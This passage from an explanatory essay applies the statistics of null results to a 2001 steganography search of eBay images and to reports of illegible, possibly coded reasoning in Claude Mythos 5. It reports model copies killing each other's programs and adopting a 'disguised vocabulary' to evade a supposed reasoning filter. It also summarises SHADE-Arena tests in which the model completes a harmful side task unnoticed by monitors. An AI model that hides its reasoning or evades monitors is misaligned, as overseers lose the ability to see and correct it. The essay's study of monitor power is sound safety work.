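Multiplying the two rates also assumes that whether the scan catches a message is unrelated to its password. Suppose half the senders are careless, and the scan catches 60% of their messages and the attack opens half of those. The other half are careful, and the scan catches 20% of their messages but the attack opens none. Averaged over the two groups, the rates are still 40% and 25%, but the search finds 15% of all messages instead of 10%, because the messages that are easier to catch are also easier to open. It finds none of the careful senders' messages,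 and the newspapers' claim was about people with every reason to be careful.

Plants that went through the whole process would have avoided both assumptions. Provos and Honeyman could have asked volunteers to hide messages with passwords of their own choice, posted the pictures to auctions, and run the crawler, the scan and the attack as usual. If the search recovered 30 of 300 messages, the tester could put the overall power between about 7% and 14% without multiplying anything. The limit on hidden messages would then be between 21 and 43. Volunteers might still behave differently from terrorists, but the estimate would include losses that nobody thought of, such as damage to a picture during uploading.

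### What the search did to the newspapers' claim

The search's power against a claim rises with the number of messages the claim implies, since finding any one of them would be enough. The table combines the two calculations, assuming a 10% starting belief, JPHide messages and 10% power per message. It ignores false matches, which were very unlikely.

| Messages in the collection | Chance of missing all of them | Belief after the search |
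|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 6.2% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

The search therefore rules out the idea that people regularly posted JPHide messages on eBay, but it is little evidence against the idea that one group posted five. Provos and Honeyman favoured the explanation that hardly anybody used steganography on the internet, which also goes well beyond their evidence because all their pictures came from eBay. They are more exact in their abstract, where they say they analysed two million images and could not find a single hidden message.

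They announced that they would next search the image groups on USENET, an older network of discussion forums, and later checked about a million pictures from there, again without finding a hidden message. If the power was the same, the limit for the combined three million pictures is still about 30 JPHide messages, not 60, because 60 messages would have produced six finds on average, with about a 0.2% chance of none. The limit on the share of pictures carrying a message therefore falls from one in 67,000 to one in 100,000. The extra million pictures add no evidence about OutGuess 0.2, but they do cover a new source, which matters because the rumours had also mentioned "pornographic bulletin boards".

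### Reports of a private language in Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one new model. The *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, became illegible during some long training tasks. The reasoning began to contain invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, and the model typically returned to normal language shortly before it used a tool or addressed a person.

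The most extreme example comes from a card puzzle. In most of the long attempts, the text starts in ordinary English and gradually turns into strings of card symbols, arrows and hyphens, with rows of skulls, the German curse "verdammt" and a drawn-out scream. Much of it has a plausible meaning. "K♣→t2" presumably means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and "2♣→cell" means putting the two of clubs in a spare place. In another case, a Chinese word meaning roughly "prove" appeared in the middle of an English phrase.

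In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, the blogger Belshaw (2026) was uneasy about the models "seemingly inventing their own internal language". According to an AI-written summary on his site, he considers the behaviour closer to compression than to a true private language, and warns that conspiracy theorists may misread it. Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, showed a milder form. According to its system card, quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, there was "some increase in illegible thinking" but generally not "fully inscrutable content".

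Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 writes text that people struggle to read. It had another Claude model rate how hard the reasoning was to follow in about 2,900 test conversations per model, and Mythos 5 scored clearly worse than three earlier models. The claim that this text also carries content the model is concealing from its readers is separate, and legibility ratings can't test it, because shorthand can be unreadable without hiding anything and a good code would look like ordinary text.

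The card reports one case of attempted disguise. Several copies of Mythos 5 working on maths problems accidentally ended up in the same directory and began to shut down one another's programs. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic's routine monitoring caught this, and the company observed no other fight of this kind. With one case found instead of none, the upper limit on the true number rises from about 3/p to 4.7/p. The value of p is unknown, but it is probably higher for agents that announce a disguise in readable text than for any that adopt one silently.

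### Did anyone plant a coded message?

Anthropic's review of the training record covered several hundred thousand transcripts. Claude models summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. The researchers saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals, and the only clear cases of deception they saw were at least roughly aimed at solving the task.

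This process has several steps, and their powers multiply, as they did for the eBay pictures. A summary keeps the gist of a text and discards its exact wording. Unless the summarising model happened to detect it, a code hidden in a model's choice of synonyms would be lost at the first step, leaving the rating model with nothing to rate. Suppose the review covered 300,000 transcripts and found no coded messages. If it would catch half of all coded messages, there could be up to about six, or one in 50,000 transcripts. If it would catch 1%, there could be up to about 300, or one in 1,000.

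Anthropic's accounts of the training review, the behavioural tests and the monitoring of reasoning describe no experiment that would measure this power by planting coded messages in the reasoning. Some of the reported tests do include other kinds of planted behaviour. In SHADE-Arena, the tester tells the model to carry out a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. Mythos 5 almost never finished the side task unnoticed when the monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded in 14.4% of attempts when the monitor could see only the visible output. A prompt designed to keep the side task out of the reasoning raised the success rate to 9.2% even when the monitor could read the reasoning.

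The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test and reported that a weak monitor given only the model's actions had an AUC below 0.6, not much better than guessing. These tests are proper positive controls for sabotage monitors, and they give a reason for caution about any monitor that finds no sabotage. They are not controls for a private language, because nobody told the model to put the side task into code.

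Another test gave the model a secret password and had a second model try to extract it, in 150 conversations for each Claude model. This measures whether a model can withhold the password, not whether it can pass it to an accomplice in a hidden message.

A control for the private-language claim would be simple to build. Someone would rewrite legible reasoning about card puzzles in the same jargon and add an out-of-place statement, such as "I think this is a test", to half the samples. The reviewers would receive these samples unlabeled among the real ones. The share of planted statements they report is their power, and any hidden statements they report in the other half are false alarms. A second set could hide the statement in ordinary-looking prose, since a well-designed code would be hidden there.

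### How to word a null result

A null result supports a claim that specifies what the tester searched, which channels the test could detect, how often it caught them when planted, and what it found. Omitting the detectable channels and the detection rate turns the claim that this test found no hidden message into a claim that none exists.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, states that "our monitoring did not find any instances" of strategic deception and several other behaviours. This wording names the method and does not claim that the behaviours never occurred. It would be more informative alongside the share of planted instances that the monitoring catches.

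| Null result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| JPHide on eBay | "We opened no messages in two million pictures. If a quarter of users chose guessable passwords, at most about 30 JPHide messages could have escaped us." |
| OutGuess 0.2 on eBay | "Our scan could not have detected this program, so we have no result for it." |
| Training review of Mythos 5 | "Reviewers who worked mainly from summaries noticed no concealed messages. Nobody has measured how often they would notice one." |
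| A chatbot's replies, after three misses in 60 plants | "We found no sign of a sentence-initial code. Our test catches at least 86% of such codes in replies of this length." |

The third wording is rightly weak. It doesn't make a private language any more likely, though people sometimes treat a test without controls as suspicious in itself. The test's likelihood fraction is unknown, but it lies between zero and one if the test does no worse than chance, so belief in a private language should stay the same or fall.

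Even the fourth result doesn't justify saying "there is no code" or "the claim has been debunked". But "the tests were inconclusive" is too weak when a test with known high power has found nothing. If the result lowers a tester's belief in the claim from 10% to below 2%, the tester should report that change.

### What the claimant owes

Someone who reports something odd in a chatbot's replies has little to prove until a good test has been run. The report may be right, and a tester who hasn't measured the test's power shouldn't demand proof. But if a test that catches nearly all planted signals of the kind described finds nothing in the contested text, the claimant needs to offer something new to give others a reason to keep looking.

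Someone who claims that a hidden channel exists can help by describing it precisely enough for somebody else to plant a test copy. The newspapers of 2001 never gave such a description, so Provos and Honeyman had to test for programs that the alleged senders may never have used. If the claimant changes the description after a null result, the new version still has only the small chance of being true that it had before the test.

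A claimant who says they can read the messages can offer better evidence by acting as the detector. Suppose they believe that a chatbot sends coded messages only to them. A helper sends 20 new prompts from the claimant's account and the same 20 from a stranger's, with the same model and settings. For each prompt, the claimant sees the two replies without labels and picks the one they think contains the message. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

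This test also needs a power figure. Someone who can recognise the right reply 80% of the time will get at least 15 correct in about 80% of attempts, so a failure counts fairly heavily against their claim. Someone who is right only 60% of the time will get at least 15 in about 13% of attempts, and would need a much longer test. The claimant should state how reliable their reading is before the helper sends the first prompt, so that the two of them can choose the number of pairs.

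Some claimants will object that no test of the text could reveal the code. If they mean a channel the provider has hidden well, they need evidence from outside the text, such as a document, a witness or an inspection of the software. Until they have it, other people can leave the claim at whatever small probability it had and stop testing the replies.
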